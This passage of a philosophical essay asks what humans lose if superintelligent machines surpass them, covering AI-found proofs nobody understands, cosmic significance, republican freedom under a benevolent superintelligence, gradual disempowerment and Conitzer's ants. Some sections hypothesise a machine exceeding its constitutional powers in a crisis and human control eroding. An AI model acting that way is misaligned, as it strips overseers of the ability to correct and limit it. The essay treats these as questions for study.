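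The story's parents suffer a more serious loss. If they choose the therapy for a child, they must either watch the child become incomprehensible to them or keep it away from other metahumans, which would deprive it terribly. Hardly any parents still choose the therapy. Failing to understand their child hurts them because, unlike failing to understand a stranger's physics, it comes between them and someone they love.

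### Proofs that nobody has understood

In 2026, OpenAI set some 10,000 AI agents to work for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the resulting proof but could learn very little from the 166-page paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that it doesn't show which parts are important and which are routine. Mathematicians trusted the result because the accompanying Lean code passed the computer's checks. The Cambridge team later found that the code and the paper do not match, so a reader who mastered the paper might still not understand the proof that the computer checked.

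The five physicists who approved OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof confirmed that its roughly million-line Lean code corresponds to the problem. According to Mint, they said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page version in ordinary language.

The Riemann proof has had the most checking. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, separately confirmed that all 175,187 of its modules compile and that its main theorems assume nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each Millennium problem, still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that Levent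 Alpöge, who found the proof with Claude, warned in a footnote that his own summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". On the same day, he and Tristan Buckmaster released a result on Navier–Stokes for a fluid with no outside force. Outsiders had not yet checked that result when the newspaper reported on it.

Mathematicians disagree about how much a proof is worth if nobody understands it. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release one that its author did not fully understand. James Maynard of Oxford was 98 or 99% sure the proof was correct, but said mathematicians had really wanted to know why the Riemann hypothesis was true. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge and wrote that "the work on RH can begin". He agreed with Jacob Tsimerman that people who do mathematics for personal glory are now in the wrong place, while those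 who do it for understanding have much to look forward to. Akshay Venkatesh, who won the Fields Medal in 2018, had already written that mechanization would change people's idea of what mathematics is. Lederman takes him to suggest that mathematics may come to be about human understanding rather than answers.

Even an obscure proof is useful. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* points out that many published results assume the Riemann Hypothesis, so a proof would establish them all. But mathematicians wanted more than usefulness from a proof long before language models existed. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check far more cases than a person reasonably could. William Thurston later wrote that the controversy over their proof came from people's desire to understand it as well as know that the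 theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about its correctness.

So far, the proofs have been hard to understand mostly because they are long and poorly written. Alpöge says his code "is full of garbage" and expects most of the argument to become unnecessary once somebody finds a simpler one. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has drafted an explanation of the methods for other mathematicians. Human understanding is months behind the machines' results and may take years to catch up, but nobody has shown that any of these proofs contains an idea too deep for humans.

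Terence Tao has a different worry. In The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026), he says he is overwhelmed by "an existential crisis in my field". He thinks that when a machine simply solves a problem, mathematicians miss the insights and collaborations that the search would have produced. Better writing would not restore these. How much people miss depends on what they would have achieved without the machine. For Navier–Stokes the loss may be large, because mathematicians were already close to a solution and might have found one they understood. The loss looks smaller for Yang–Mills, which stayed open for decades. OpenAI's proof builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s.

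### Whether understanding is good in itself

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard illustrates the difference between knowledge and understanding with a child whose house has burned down. His father tells him that faulty wiring caused the fire, so the child knows why the house burned down. But if he has no idea how wiring could start a fire, he doesn't understand why. Alison Hills suggests tests for understanding, such as whether a person can explain the matter in her own words and draw the right conclusion in a similar case. By these tests, nobody yet fully understands why the Riemann Hypothesis is true, although thousands of people now know that it is.

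Suppose two retired women are equally happy and do as much as each other for other people. One understands why there are seasons, why her grandchildren resemble her and why bread rises. The other knows the same facts but has never grasped the reasons for them. I think the first woman has something good that the second lacks, though not something so important that anyone should pity the second. A hedonist will say that we are really thinking of the pleasure of working things out, and it is hard to be sure that we aren't. A perfectionist has a better explanation, which is that understanding something exercises reason and memorizing it hardly does.

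The value of understanding must also depend on its subject. Understanding every detail of the plumbing in a demolished office block does little for someone's life. Lederman similarly holds that understanding how penicillin works may matter mainly because of what it lets people do, while understanding mathematics or the nature of our existence is plausibly good in itself.

If understanding is good in itself, people can get this good from a machine's explanations. A student who works through Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes may understand it as well as Euclid did, even though he had it first. She would not understand why the theorem is true if her teacher only told her that it was. In *The bittersweet desire for intelligence*, Kim Dae-shik, a professor at the Korean university KAIST, sees a danger that people would receive only verdicts. He compares future humans to pets,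 since "Nobody needs to explain a veterinarian's prescription to a dog." The dog gets no explanation because it couldn't follow one. Humans would be in the dog's position only for truths with no explanation short or simple enough for them to follow, or if the machines did not provide the explanations.

Lederman agrees that people could enjoy understanding things that machines discovered first, but he finds little comfort in this because he was trained to produce knowledge, not just to acquire it. His grief is reasonable, but it is about losing a role. Someone who never had that role could learn everything he learns without sharing his grief.

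### Taking science on trust

Most people already accept nearly all of science on trust. They take antibiotics without knowing what a bacterial cell wall is. Experts do the same outside their own specialities, and sometimes within them. The proof of one mathematical theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, runs to many thousands of pages by about a hundred authors, and few people, if any, have ever understood all of it.

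If machines alone understood some part of science, a baker in Lyon who had never wondered about prime numbers would have the same thoughts as before. It is hard to see how she would be worse off because a machine understood it instead of a mathematician in Chicago. She might say that she shares in what humanity knows, but she would then need to explain how a stranger's understanding improves her life when she gets nothing from it, not even pride.

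She does have the chance to find out, though, and she could lose it. If she became curious, she could ask a human expert or take a course, and her daughter could become an expert herself. People value such opportunities even when they don't use them, just as they can value living near the sea even if they rarely go. If parts of the best science had no explanation that a human could follow, nobody would have the chance to understand those parts. Machines that taught well would give her more opportunities to understand everything else.

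Human experts also check one another's work. The proof-checking software Lean can replace some of this checking in mathematics, but Hindustan Times points out that medicine and materials science have nothing comparable. Patients who took a drug that no human understood would have to rely on trials and the machine's output, which raises questions about safety and whether they could properly consent.

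The benign case involves no loss of understanding, since whatever only the machines can grasp was already beyond humans before the machines existed. The loss begins when people have to live among things machines have designed. A medieval villager knew how his plough, his roof and his bread were made. Someone born in 2100 might know far more physics and still be unable to find any human who could tell her why her medicine works or why the city put a road where it did. Even if everything worked perfectly, that would be a real loss if understanding is valuable for its own sake. The cause would be obscure design rather than superior intelligence, and tax codes written by human lawyers have had the same effect.

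### Kahane on cosmic significance

Pascal was terrified by the silence of infinite space, and many people since have felt that humans cannot matter much in so large a universe. In *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, the philosopher Guy Kahane (2013) argues that the size of the universe is the wrong thing to worry about. A woman's agony is just as bad in a vast hall as in a cupboard. But if the hall were full of other people in agony, an onlooker would have less attention to give her.

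Kahane therefore distinguishes value from significance. A thing's intrinsic value depends only on what it is like. Its significance is how much attention and concern it deserves, which also depends on what else of value is in view. A stain on a suit deserves a little attention on an ordinary morning and none at the scene of a terrible accident, although the stain is no different. To judge how significant humans are in the cosmos, we would have to consider everything of value in it.

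Nearly all of the universe is empty space, rock and gas, which have little or no value in themselves. Most people agree that human lives have value. If there is no life elsewhere, life on Earth is the only thing in the universe that deserves concern. Humans share the Earth with other animals that can suffer, so Kahane must also claim that human intelligence, and what it makes possible, has a special value. He thinks nearly everyone accepts some version of this. It follows that humans have immense cosmic significance if they are alone, but Kahane considers it an open question whether they are.

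Machines could end this significance even if there is no life on other planets. Lovett and Riedener (2019), in *On Keeping Things in Proportion*, explore a view that makes the point easy to calculate. On this view, which they call Proportionalism, how much it is fitting to care about a thing depends on its share of the world's total value. Let $V_h$, $V_a$ and $V_m$ be the value of humans, other animals and machines. The human share is

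$$\frac{V_h}{V_h + V_a + V_m}.$$

Suppose that eight billion humans have a total value of 8 units and all other animals a total of 2. (The figures are invented, and many people would give the animals more.)

| World | Humans | Other animals | Machines | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine minds | 8 | 2 | 0 | 80% |
| Superintelligent machines without value of their own | 8 | 2 | 0 | 80% |
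| A billion machines, each worth 90 humans | 8 | 2 | 90 | 8% |
| Eleven billion machines, each worth 90 humans | 8 | 2 | 990 | 0.8% |

In the last world, the human share has fallen to a hundredth of what it was. It fell because the machines have value, not because they are intelligent. Value and intelligence need not go together, just as moral status and intelligence need not. So humans could lose either their cosmic significance or their cognitive primacy without losing the other.

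### A smaller share

The figure for humans is 8 in every row of the table, so new minds reduce only the human share of total value. Danaher (2013), in *Are we cosmically insignificant?*, similarly argues that the size of the universe cannot reduce the value of anything valuable in itself. The number of people in the world has more than tripled since 1950, so each person's share of all human value has fallen by more than two thirds, yet hardly anyone regards the birth of other people's children as a personal loss. The levelling-down objection applies here too, since humans could raise their share from 80% to 100% by killing every other animal.

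Kahane does think that being alone would add to human value, as a broken antique statue is worth more if it is the only one of its kind. If he is right, new minds could take away this extra value as well as the share. But the statue's rarity benefits its owner or admirers, not the statue itself, and a rare orchid does not flourish more than a common one. Someone who says that humans benefit from being rare needs to explain how, and would struggle to show that eight billion humans are rare.

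Significance is also different from wellbeing. If the only person left alive in the universe were in constant pain, her pain would be the most significant thing in existence, but that would not make her life any better. Kahane's *Importance, Fame, And Death* argues that importance can still be good for the person who has it if it comes from a positive impact and reflects her own agency. A doctor who ends an epidemic might meet these conditions. People do not meet them just by being born into a species with a large share of the universe's value, so the share that machines would take away is not the kind of importance Kahane thinks is good for people.

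Humans might even become more important by making the machines. Kahane's *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact* describes a view on which something's importance depends on how much difference it makes to value. On this view, the people who built the machines in the last row of the table would be responsible for 990 of the 1,000 units of value, far more than anyone has brought about before. But Kahane argues that causal impact isn't necessary for importance, so he doesn't have to say that humans need such an achievement to matter.

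This is less consoling than it seems. A few thousand engineers and the people who paid them would deserve most of the credit, and a nurse in Lima would deserve very little. If the machines suffered, their makers would be important for causing harm, as people who start wars are. And if producing valuable descendants were enough to make something important, the first living cell would be more important than any human. Kahane's condition about agency excludes the cell, which intended nothing, but it also excludes most humans alive when the machines arrive.

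How much significance humans have to lose depends partly on how much value exists elsewhere in the universe. Suppose that a million other planets each hold as much value as the Earth does now. The human share of the total is then already less than one part in a million, and adding 990 units of machine value would shrink that share by only about one part in ten thousand. People alive today do not know whether they live in that universe or in an otherwise empty one, and, as with the superior beings in a distant galaxy, the answer does not seem to affect how well their lives go.

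Unlike the loss of understanding, the loss of significance can occur in the benign case. If the machines on the far side of the Moon are conscious and have good lives, the human share of all value falls as soon as they exist, even if they never send a message. But their existence leaves every human life as it was and adds a great deal of value to the universe. An enormous number of contented mice living there would lower the human share just as much, so the fall doesn't depend on the machines being more intelligent than humans.

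## Freedom under a benevolent superior

The gorilla problem compares humans facing superior machines to gorillas, which now depend on humans for their survival. In *Human Compatible* (2019), quoted in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell defines it as the question of whether humans can "maintain their supremacy and autonomy" alongside much more intelligent machines.

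People mostly use the comparison with human control of other species to warn of danger. AI Impacts lists several objections to it, including that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not control them, and that humans may control other species because they pass on knowledge through culture, not because individual humans are clever. These objections concern whether superior machines would take control, not what would be wrong with that control if the machines treated people well.

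Some gorillas already live under fairly benevolent control. Rangers protect the thousand or so mountain gorillas of central Africa from poachers, vets treat their injuries, and their numbers have grown since the 1980s. But they keep their forest only because people want them to have it. If the governments there decided to turn the land into farms, the gorillas could not stop them. Many philosophers would say a human in the same position was not free.

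### The slave with a kind master

On one familiar view, called freedom as non-interference, people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. Philip Pettit has developed a rival view, freedom as non-domination. People are dominated when someone else has the power to interfere with their choices at will, even if that person never uses it. Philosophers call Pettit's view republican, after a tradition of political thought that goes back to ancient Rome.

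The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes the standard example, a group of slaves whose master may whip them whenever he likes but generally leaves them alone. If freedom is non-interference, these slaves have a good deal of it. A slave would even become freer by learning to read his master's moods and please him. Republicans find this absurd, because the master still has as much power over him as before. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in 1838, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

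A person can also face interference without domination. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice. If she begs for it at midnight and he refuses, he interferes with her choice, but on her own instructions. If he had taken the key because he thought she drank too much, he would be dominating her, even if he refused her on the same nights. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies republican ideas to AI, accordingly treats the absence of interference as neither necessary nor sufficient for freedom.

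### A machine that could always overrule people

Suppose a superintelligence could override any human choice but never does so wrongly. A nurse wants to leave her hospital and open a bakery. The machine can see that the bakery will probably fail, but it leaves her alone because the decision is hers. On the non-interference view, she is as free as if the machine did not exist, and freer if it also keeps burglars out of her shop.

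The answer is different under Pettit's 1997 definition, which says that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices that the other is in a position to make. We have assumed that the machine can interfere, and the nurse is in a position to open a bakery, so the remaining question is whether the machine's power is arbitrary. Pettit calls power arbitrary if nothing forces whoever holds it to respect people's interests as they themselves see them, even if the holder acts only for good reasons. He now prefers to call such power "uncontrolled". Nobody can force the machine to do anything, so it dominates the nurse even though it will never wrong her.

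*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) reaches this conclusion about any superintelligence, however friendly. Sparrow thinks citizens are free under a government only if they can check its power, in the last resort by overthrowing it, and he doubts that anyone could overthrow a superintelligence. He adds that free citizens can look one another in the eye, whereas people would have a strong incentive to pander to the machine. The nurse would not have that incentive, since a machine that never acts wrongly would not punish her for failing to flatter it. Sparrow can reply that she would still know she was free to bake only because the machine let her.

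The two views of freedom disagree about several arrangements.

| Arrangement | Does anyone interfere? | Does anyone dominate? |
|---|---|---|
| A kind master who leaves his slaves alone | No | Yes |
| A state that collects taxes under its citizens' equal control | Yes | No |
| A superintelligence that could override people and never does | No | Yes |
| An equally intelligent machine on the Moon that cannot affect the Earth | No | No |

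The second row follows Pettit's *On the People's Terms*, which argues that a state can coerce its citizens without dominating them if they share control over it equally. The last two rows affect the benign case, in which nobody becomes less free. If freedom is non-interference, the machines on the Moon need only leave people alone. On the republican view, the machines must also be unable to interfere.

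The machines in those two rows are equally intelligent, so the domination comes from power, not from the loss of cognitive primacy. A fairly stupid machine could dominate a city's residents if it alone controlled their water. But superior intelligence could make domination much harder to end. The slaves of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, defeated their masters in a war that began in 1791, which they could do because their masters were no cleverer than they were. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that republicans usually respond to domination by reforming institutions or replacing officials. If the domination comes from a permanent gap in ability, these remedies may not be able to end it.

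### Good conduct that nobody controls

The example of the kind master may mislead us about a perfectly reliable machine. Real masters died or ran into debt. In Harriet Beecher Stowe's novel *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852), the kindly Mr Shelby sells Tom to pay what he owes. The law also treated slaves as property, which insulted them even in a kind household. Part of our horror at the example may come from this risk and insult, and the nurse's machine involves neither.

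Some critics think that risk is the whole explanation, and that "non-domination" is only an obscure name for security against interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that an exceptionally kind master may give his slaves that security but is still their master. Republicans want to make him "less of a master", and improving his character does not do that.

To separate security from control, imagine two towns where machines run the courts and the waterworks. For a hundred years both machines do exactly what the residents would want on reflection, and it is certain that they always will. The residents of the first town have a switch that would stop their machine, but they never use it. The second town has no switch, and its residents have no other control over their machine. People in both towns feel equally content.

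The two towns seem to differ little in wellbeing. A hedonist will find no difference, and having a switch but never using it exercises none of the capacities that perfectionists value. Some residents of the second town may want to be in charge of their own affairs, and a desire theorist can count that frustrated desire against their machine. Their desire is more plausibly about their own lives than the desire for humans to be the most intelligent species.

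The second town may still have grounds for complaint. Before the reforms of the late nineteenth century, an English husband gained control of much of his wife's property. A wife whose husband always spent it as she wished lost no money, but she could object that he should never have had that authority. Rost borrows David Estlund's term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that knowing better than other people gives someone the right to rule them. So a machine that claimed authority over people because of its intellect would wrong them, even if its rule made their lives go well.

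Simply having power is less clearly a wrong. If two strangers survive a shipwreck and one is far stronger, the stronger one dominates the other on Pettit's account, but does not wrong him just by being strong. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, imagines a civilization of benevolent aliens who could interfere with humans but would do so only when it was right. If they have always existed, Aristotle was never free in Pettit's sense. Luck finds it suspect to wish that no such aliens existed, and notes that the argument against them would also count against God. A republican could answer that Aristotle did not depend on the aliens, whereas people would depend on a machine that ran their waterworks.

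Luck also argues that we should not want complete freedom from domination. He describes a future in which humans, corrupted by luxury, decide to attack other civilizations that might threaten them. A machine that could never act against human interests would allow the attack, so Luck prefers one that would step in. He concludes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone stopping them for the right reasons. Most people would agree that the machine should stop the attack. But this example only justifies giving a machine the power to prevent atrocities, not power over the nurse's bakery.

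### Three masters and a village well

If domination depends on what others could do, ordinary people may already dominate one another. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could interfere with him together, though none could do so without another's help. If one master is hostile and the other two are kind, the slave depends on the kindness of those two. If all three are kind, he still depends on their kindness.

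Everyone who lives in society is in a similar position. Simpson describes a Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of India's caste system, who draws water from a well where upper-caste villagers might once have lynched him. Suppose every villager has sincerely rejected caste, and the man no longer thinks of danger. Only their convictions protect him, and Pettit says other people's goodwill isn't enough for freedom. The state could protect him, but citizens strong enough to control the state are also strong enough to crush any one of them. Simpson concludes that nobody can be free in Pettit's sense. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2018) reject his charge that republicans are inconsistent in wanting the law to protect each individual securely and the people to control the state that makes the law.

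Niko Kolodny has suggested, without endorsing it, a test that republicans could use in their defence. On this test, one person dominates another if he would succeed in interfering with the other if he wanted to, with everyone else's intentions held fixed as far as possible. A single villager would fail because his neighbours would not join him, so no villager dominates the man at the well, and a coalition that nobody has formed does not count. Simpson argues that Pettit cannot limit domination to single agents in this way.

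The superintelligence dominates people even by Kolodny's test, because it needs no help to override them. If Simpson is right, people were unfree before it arrived, but it could still make them less free, since domination comes in degrees. Power that several people have to combine is also safer. If each of three masters has an independent 10% chance of turning cruel, the chance that at least two do is

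$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028,$$

or 2.8%, compared with 10% for a single master who could act alone. Pettit cannot define freedom by such odds, because he says that even a very unlikely abuse of power leaves people unfree as long as nothing outside the master's own will prevents it.

Kolodny's test gives an odd result if a million machines share the superintelligence's power. No single machine could override a human, so none would dominate anyone, although together they could do everything the superintelligence could. How much this should reassure people depends on how independent the machines are, since a million copies of one system might all change their behavior at once.

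### A machine that cannot want to interfere

A volcano can destroy a village without dominating it, because a volcano has no will. A superintelligence with no will of its own might not dominate anyone either. But then people would have to decide what it did, and those people would dominate everyone else. If a company could redirect the machine that runs a town's waterworks, the people in charge of the company would dominate the town, with the machine as their extremely capable tool.

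A more difficult case is a machine that has goals but cannot form a desire to act against people. According to Simpson, Pettit allows that an inner obstacle can remove domination if it really disables someone, as a phobia does. A man with an overwhelming fear of doors could not dominate you by threatening to shut one. Sparrow doubts that something with such fixed limits on its desires would be an agent, or genuinely intelligent. Luck replies that most people cannot form a desire to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them less of an agent.

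Luck's reply seems right, but it also creates a problem for the example of the kind master. If a master is incapable of wanting to be cruel, he might not dominate his slaves. Republicans could answer that his character might change and that the law still lets him sell them. Neither answer works against a machine whose motives can't change and that has no legal right to sell anyone. Republicans would have to say that people are unfree under a machine that can never want to harm them, or accept that a superior's character can sometimes be good enough to make its subjects free.

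### Mild despotism

Both towns could also have problems that a switch would not solve. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), the French political thinker Alexis de Tocqueville described a new kind of despotism that democratic nations might fall into. An immense power would provide for people's needs, manage their main affairs and arrange their pleasures. It would be mild and would rarely force anyone to do anything, but it would regulate daily life with small rules until people lost the habit of acting for themselves.

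Tocqueville's citizens elect this power. They console themselves for having guardians by thinking that they chose them, and they stop being dependent only long enough to vote. Tocqueville doubted that people who had given up directing their own affairs would choose their rulers well. So the residents of the first town might keep their switch but gradually lose the judgement to know when to use it. This would be a loss by perfectionist standards, and it could happen even if the machine never interfered with anyone, perhaps just because it answered every question before people had thought about it.

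Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, explains why human participation in a decision can matter even when it does not improve the result. A patient with cancer mainly wants the most accurate diagnosis and may not care whether a doctor or a machine makes it, but a defendant facing prison has reason to care who sentences him, even if a robot judge would be less biased. A human judge is a fellow citizen who lives under the same laws and can answer for the decision, and Tasioulas thinks this reciprocity is central to the rule of law.

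Tasioulas makes a similar point about democracy. A government could make people happy by putting a drug in the water supply, but he thinks a good life consists in succeeding at worthwhile activities, which nobody can do passively. He also thinks that taking part in government affirms people's standing as free and equal members of a community. He calls this "civic dignity". It is a form of status dignity, not intrinsic dignity, which people would keep under any government. Not everyone values this standing highly. In a 2021 poll he cites, 51% of Europeans wanted AI to replace at least some of their members of parliament.

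One vote among fifty million gives a person very little influence, so someone who only votes may lose little if a machine takes over. People who sit on juries or run a school board have more to lose, and Tocqueville thought such local work was where Americans learned to be free. A superior intellect may also have less to offer in politics than in medicine. Tasioulas argues that some choices have several good answers and no best one. Teaching may suit a person better than surgery, for example, but there may be no single occupation that is best for her. If a town has to choose between a library and a swimming pool, a machine can correct the cost estimates, but there may be no other mistake for it to prevent.

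### Losing control without a conquest

The gorilla problem suggests a struggle between species, but people could also give control away. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies and states have served people partly because firms needed workers and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, all of whom could refuse to cooperate. If machines took over these roles, people would lose much of their influence, and losses in one area would lead to losses in others. A company that no longer needed employees, for example, could spend its profits on lobbying for laws that favoured machines. Kulveit and Douglas fear that this could end in catastrophe even if no machine rebelled.

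Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, described a similar process in a 2026 lecture at Harvard, which he published in Hyperdimensional. He imagines a company whose machines do everything better than people, so that human managers only slow it down. Its owners have a strong reason to step back, and competition gives other owners the same reason. Each decision to step back can make sense by itself. In the most benign version of this future, people are passengers in a very nice car that they don't steer. Ball thinks many people in AI silently regard a future like this as inevitable, and he rejects it.

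Ball uses human "primacy" to mean humanity's collective control over world affairs, not cognitive primacy. He accepts that nobody steers the world as a whole, but points out that no other species seriously competes with humans for the world's resources. He expects humans to lose cognitive primacy but thinks they should keep control. One of his reasons is that humans built civilization and are its stewards. This reason is not decisive, since people who inherit a house can still be better off letting someone else manage it. Ball also concedes that machines trained on nearly everything humans have written are heirs in some sense.

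His better argument is that a citizen does not lose her standing because her neighbour has better judgement, so she should not lose it when a more intelligent machine arrives. This is a good answer to a machine that claims a right to rule, but it doesn't rule out her choosing to hand decisions over. People already let pilots and surgeons decide things for them. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that this freedom has limits, because someone who sells himself into slavery uses his freedom to give up all future freedom. Handing over control becomes like Mill's case when people can no longer take it back. Their grandchildren would also live under the arrangement without having agreed to it.

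### Objecting, leaving and setting limits

Pettit's main remedy for domination is contestation, which means that people can challenge decisions in public and those in power have to respond. This can work despite a large gap in expertise. A legislature can make central bankers explain their decisions, and it can change the bank's mandate, although few legislators know as much about money as the bankers do. Rost argues that this works because legislators can still judge the bank's performance for themselves. With a superintelligence, they might need its help to understand what it had done, and a legal right to overrule it would be of little use if the superintelligence could stop them from exercising that right.

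Another remedy is being able to leave. The political theorist Robert Taylor argued in *Exit Left* (2017) that people are less vulnerable to an employer or a spouse when they can easily go elsewhere. But nobody could move out of reach of a superintelligence that could act anywhere. It might leave an island to people who wanted to live without it, and they would then be free from interference and able to run their own affairs. According to republicans, though, they would still live there by its permission. If there were several rival machines, people could choose among them, which would help them in the way that being free to change masters would help a slave.

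Constitutional limits would allow the machine to act only in certain areas, such as preventing pandemics. Rost describes three ways these limits could erode. Legislatures might see the machine perform well and vote to give it more to do. The machine might exceed its powers in a crisis and win approval afterwards because it succeeded. Areas such as health and housing also overlap, so it could always find a reason to extend its work from one to another. He suggests a constitution that is hard to amend, emergency rules agreed in advance, and an independent body to decide where the limits lie.

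These measures assume that somebody can enforce them. If the machine obeys the constitution only because it wants to, its subjects are like slaves whose master has promised to treat them well. Other machines could enforce the limits, but people would then depend on those machines. A sincere promise would still have value. The nurse could plan her life around the bakery, and the machine would have acknowledged that the decision is hers.

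### What ants could ask of humans

All these remedies also assume that people can understand what they are deciding about. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer tests this assumption by imagining that ants had made humans serve their wishes. The ants know about bridges and anteaters, so at first the humans build bridges and spear anteaters. The humans never study disease, so they do not know what to do when an epidemic kills the colonies.

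In the next version, humans have more discretion and take great satisfaction in killing anteaters near ant colonies, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies to spear them. The ants would hate this if they understood it, but they have no concept of an anteater farm, so a right to object to one would be useless to them.

Safer arrangements help the ants less. If humans may only give information, they can tell the ants where food is but cannot explain a fungal infection. If they may take only actions that ants would recognize, they can lead an infected ant away from the colony but cannot use an antifungal drug. In the last version, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything that humans understand. It decides, after some controversy, to send a few ants travelling at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts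 that the council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand space travel would be very different creatures.

People can object to the results of something without understanding how it works. A patient who knows no chemistry can complain that a drug makes her sick. But she needs to notice the effect and connect it to the drug, which the ants could not do with the anteater farms. Humans can also ask questions, and Conitzer accepts that the gap between humans and machines might be much smaller than the gap between ants and humans. But he thinks something important probably lies beyond human understanding, citing quantum physics, which people still find hard to grasp intuitively after a century.

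Conitzer suggests that people might be more comfortable leaving decisions to a superintelligence if there are objective facts about right and wrong, since it would be more likely than humans to discover those facts. That would give people a reason to trust its decisions, but not control over them.

People would still be able to understand many decisions, such as whether to close a school or lengthen prison sentences. A constitution could reserve these for people, and they include some of the decisions in which Tasioulas thinks human participation matters most. But the machine's other decisions could change how much the reserved ones mattered, just as the right to decide where to bridge a stream would be of little use to ants if humans had diverted it.

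## Being cared for by gods, parents and keepers

Nobody has lived under a superintelligence, but people are familiar with other cases in which someone is looked after by a being that understands much more. Believers trust God to look after them, parents raise children, owners keep dogs, and carers help adults who cannot manage alone. Life with such a machine would differ from all of these, but they can help explain when being looked after is good for someone.

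### Living below the gods

Humans have held cognitive primacy throughout recorded history, but most have believed that they shared the world with gods, angels or spirits who knew far more than they did. If ranking below other minds made life feel worthless, these people should have despaired, yet many found their greatest comfort in believing that a superior mind cared about them.

The Greek philosopher Epicurus described something close to the benign case. He taught that the gods are perfectly happy, live far away and take no interest in humans. His followers found this a relief because it freed them from fear of divine punishment, and they thought contemplating the gods could make people happier. The machines on the far side of the Moon would be much like his gods, but they would occasionally answer people's questions.

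In a 2019 report by the Pew Research Center, 36% of actively religious Americans called themselves very happy, compared with 25% of those with no religion. This gap may have little to do with feeling looked after. The sociologists Chaeyoon Lim and Robert Putnam found in 2010 that churchgoers were more satisfied with their lives mainly because of the friends they had made in their congregations. Once Lim and Putnam accounted for those friendships, private prayer and a sense of God's love made little difference.

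Belief in gods shows how people react to thinking they have superiors, but unless those gods exist, it can't show how people fare under real superiors. Faith also left people with plenty to do. Farmers who prayed for a good harvest still had to plough, and a machine that ploughed for them would change their days far more than prayer did.

### Whether people should want God to exist

Philosophers of religion have recently asked whether God's existence would be good for people, apart from whether God exists. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Axiology of Theism*, the debate grew out of a remark by Nagel, who wrote in 1997 that he didn't believe in God and hoped there was no God. Kahane (2011), in *Should We Want God to Exist?*, explained how someone could reasonably hope for this. Kahane assumes that God would be all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good, so his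 argument does not depend on God being cruel.

*On Preferring God's Non-Existence* (Kraay and Dragos, 2013) quotes Guy Kahane's main complaints. If God exists, nobody has a fully private thought or is ever truly alone. People have a part in a plan they did not make, are subordinate to a moral superior who deserves their worship, and may never be able to understand the universe completely. *If There is a Hole it is Not God-Shaped* (Kahane, 2018) illustrates the complaint about privacy with a story from Jean-Paul Sartre's childhood. Sartre was playing with matches in the bathroom when he felt God watching him, and he was outraged at the intrusion.

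Kraay and Dragos reply that limits on privacy, independence and understanding are often harmless or even beneficial. Parents rightly restrict their children's privacy, and complete privacy would let people commit appalling acts unseen. Only extreme anarchists think it is always bad to be subject to laws one did not make. Mysteries that nobody can fully solve may discourage arrogance and give people something to investigate together. Kraay and Dragos add that humans would not have any of these goods completely in a world without God either.

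Kahane answers that a king or an employer limits people's independence much less fundamentally than God would. Even a slave is his master's moral equal, but nobody is the moral equal of God. Kahane draws a comparison with a butler who devotes his whole life to serving his master. Most people find such servility distasteful however kind the master is, and they usually explain that the butler has forgotten he is anyone's equal. A kind of servility toward God would be appropriate, and Kahane thinks this would make the situation worse.

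Most of these complaints apply less to a machine than to God. Superior intelligence does not by itself bring a higher moral status, so a person who grovelled before a machine because it was clever would be making the butler's mistake. People would not owe the machine their existence, since they built it. God cannot avoid knowing what people think, but a machine could keep its microphones off, or its builders could omit them. It might still guess a great deal from what people do in public, a difficulty Kahane also notices for a God who tries not to look.

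The complaint about being part of someone else's plan also changes when the planner is a machine rather than a god. In a review of *God and the Meanings of Life*, a 2016 book by the Oxford philosopher T. J. Mawson, Goetz explains how being created for a purpose restricts people's freedom to decide what their lives are for. A specific command restricts it further, as when God sends the prophet Jonah to preach in Nineveh. Mawson thinks Sartre exaggerated this problem, and argues that God would hinder some kinds of meaning and help others, and that life with God could have more and deeper meaning overall. A machine that arrived long after humans could not have made them for a purpose. It could give them tasks, but it would have no more power than an employer to make those tasks the purpose of their lives.

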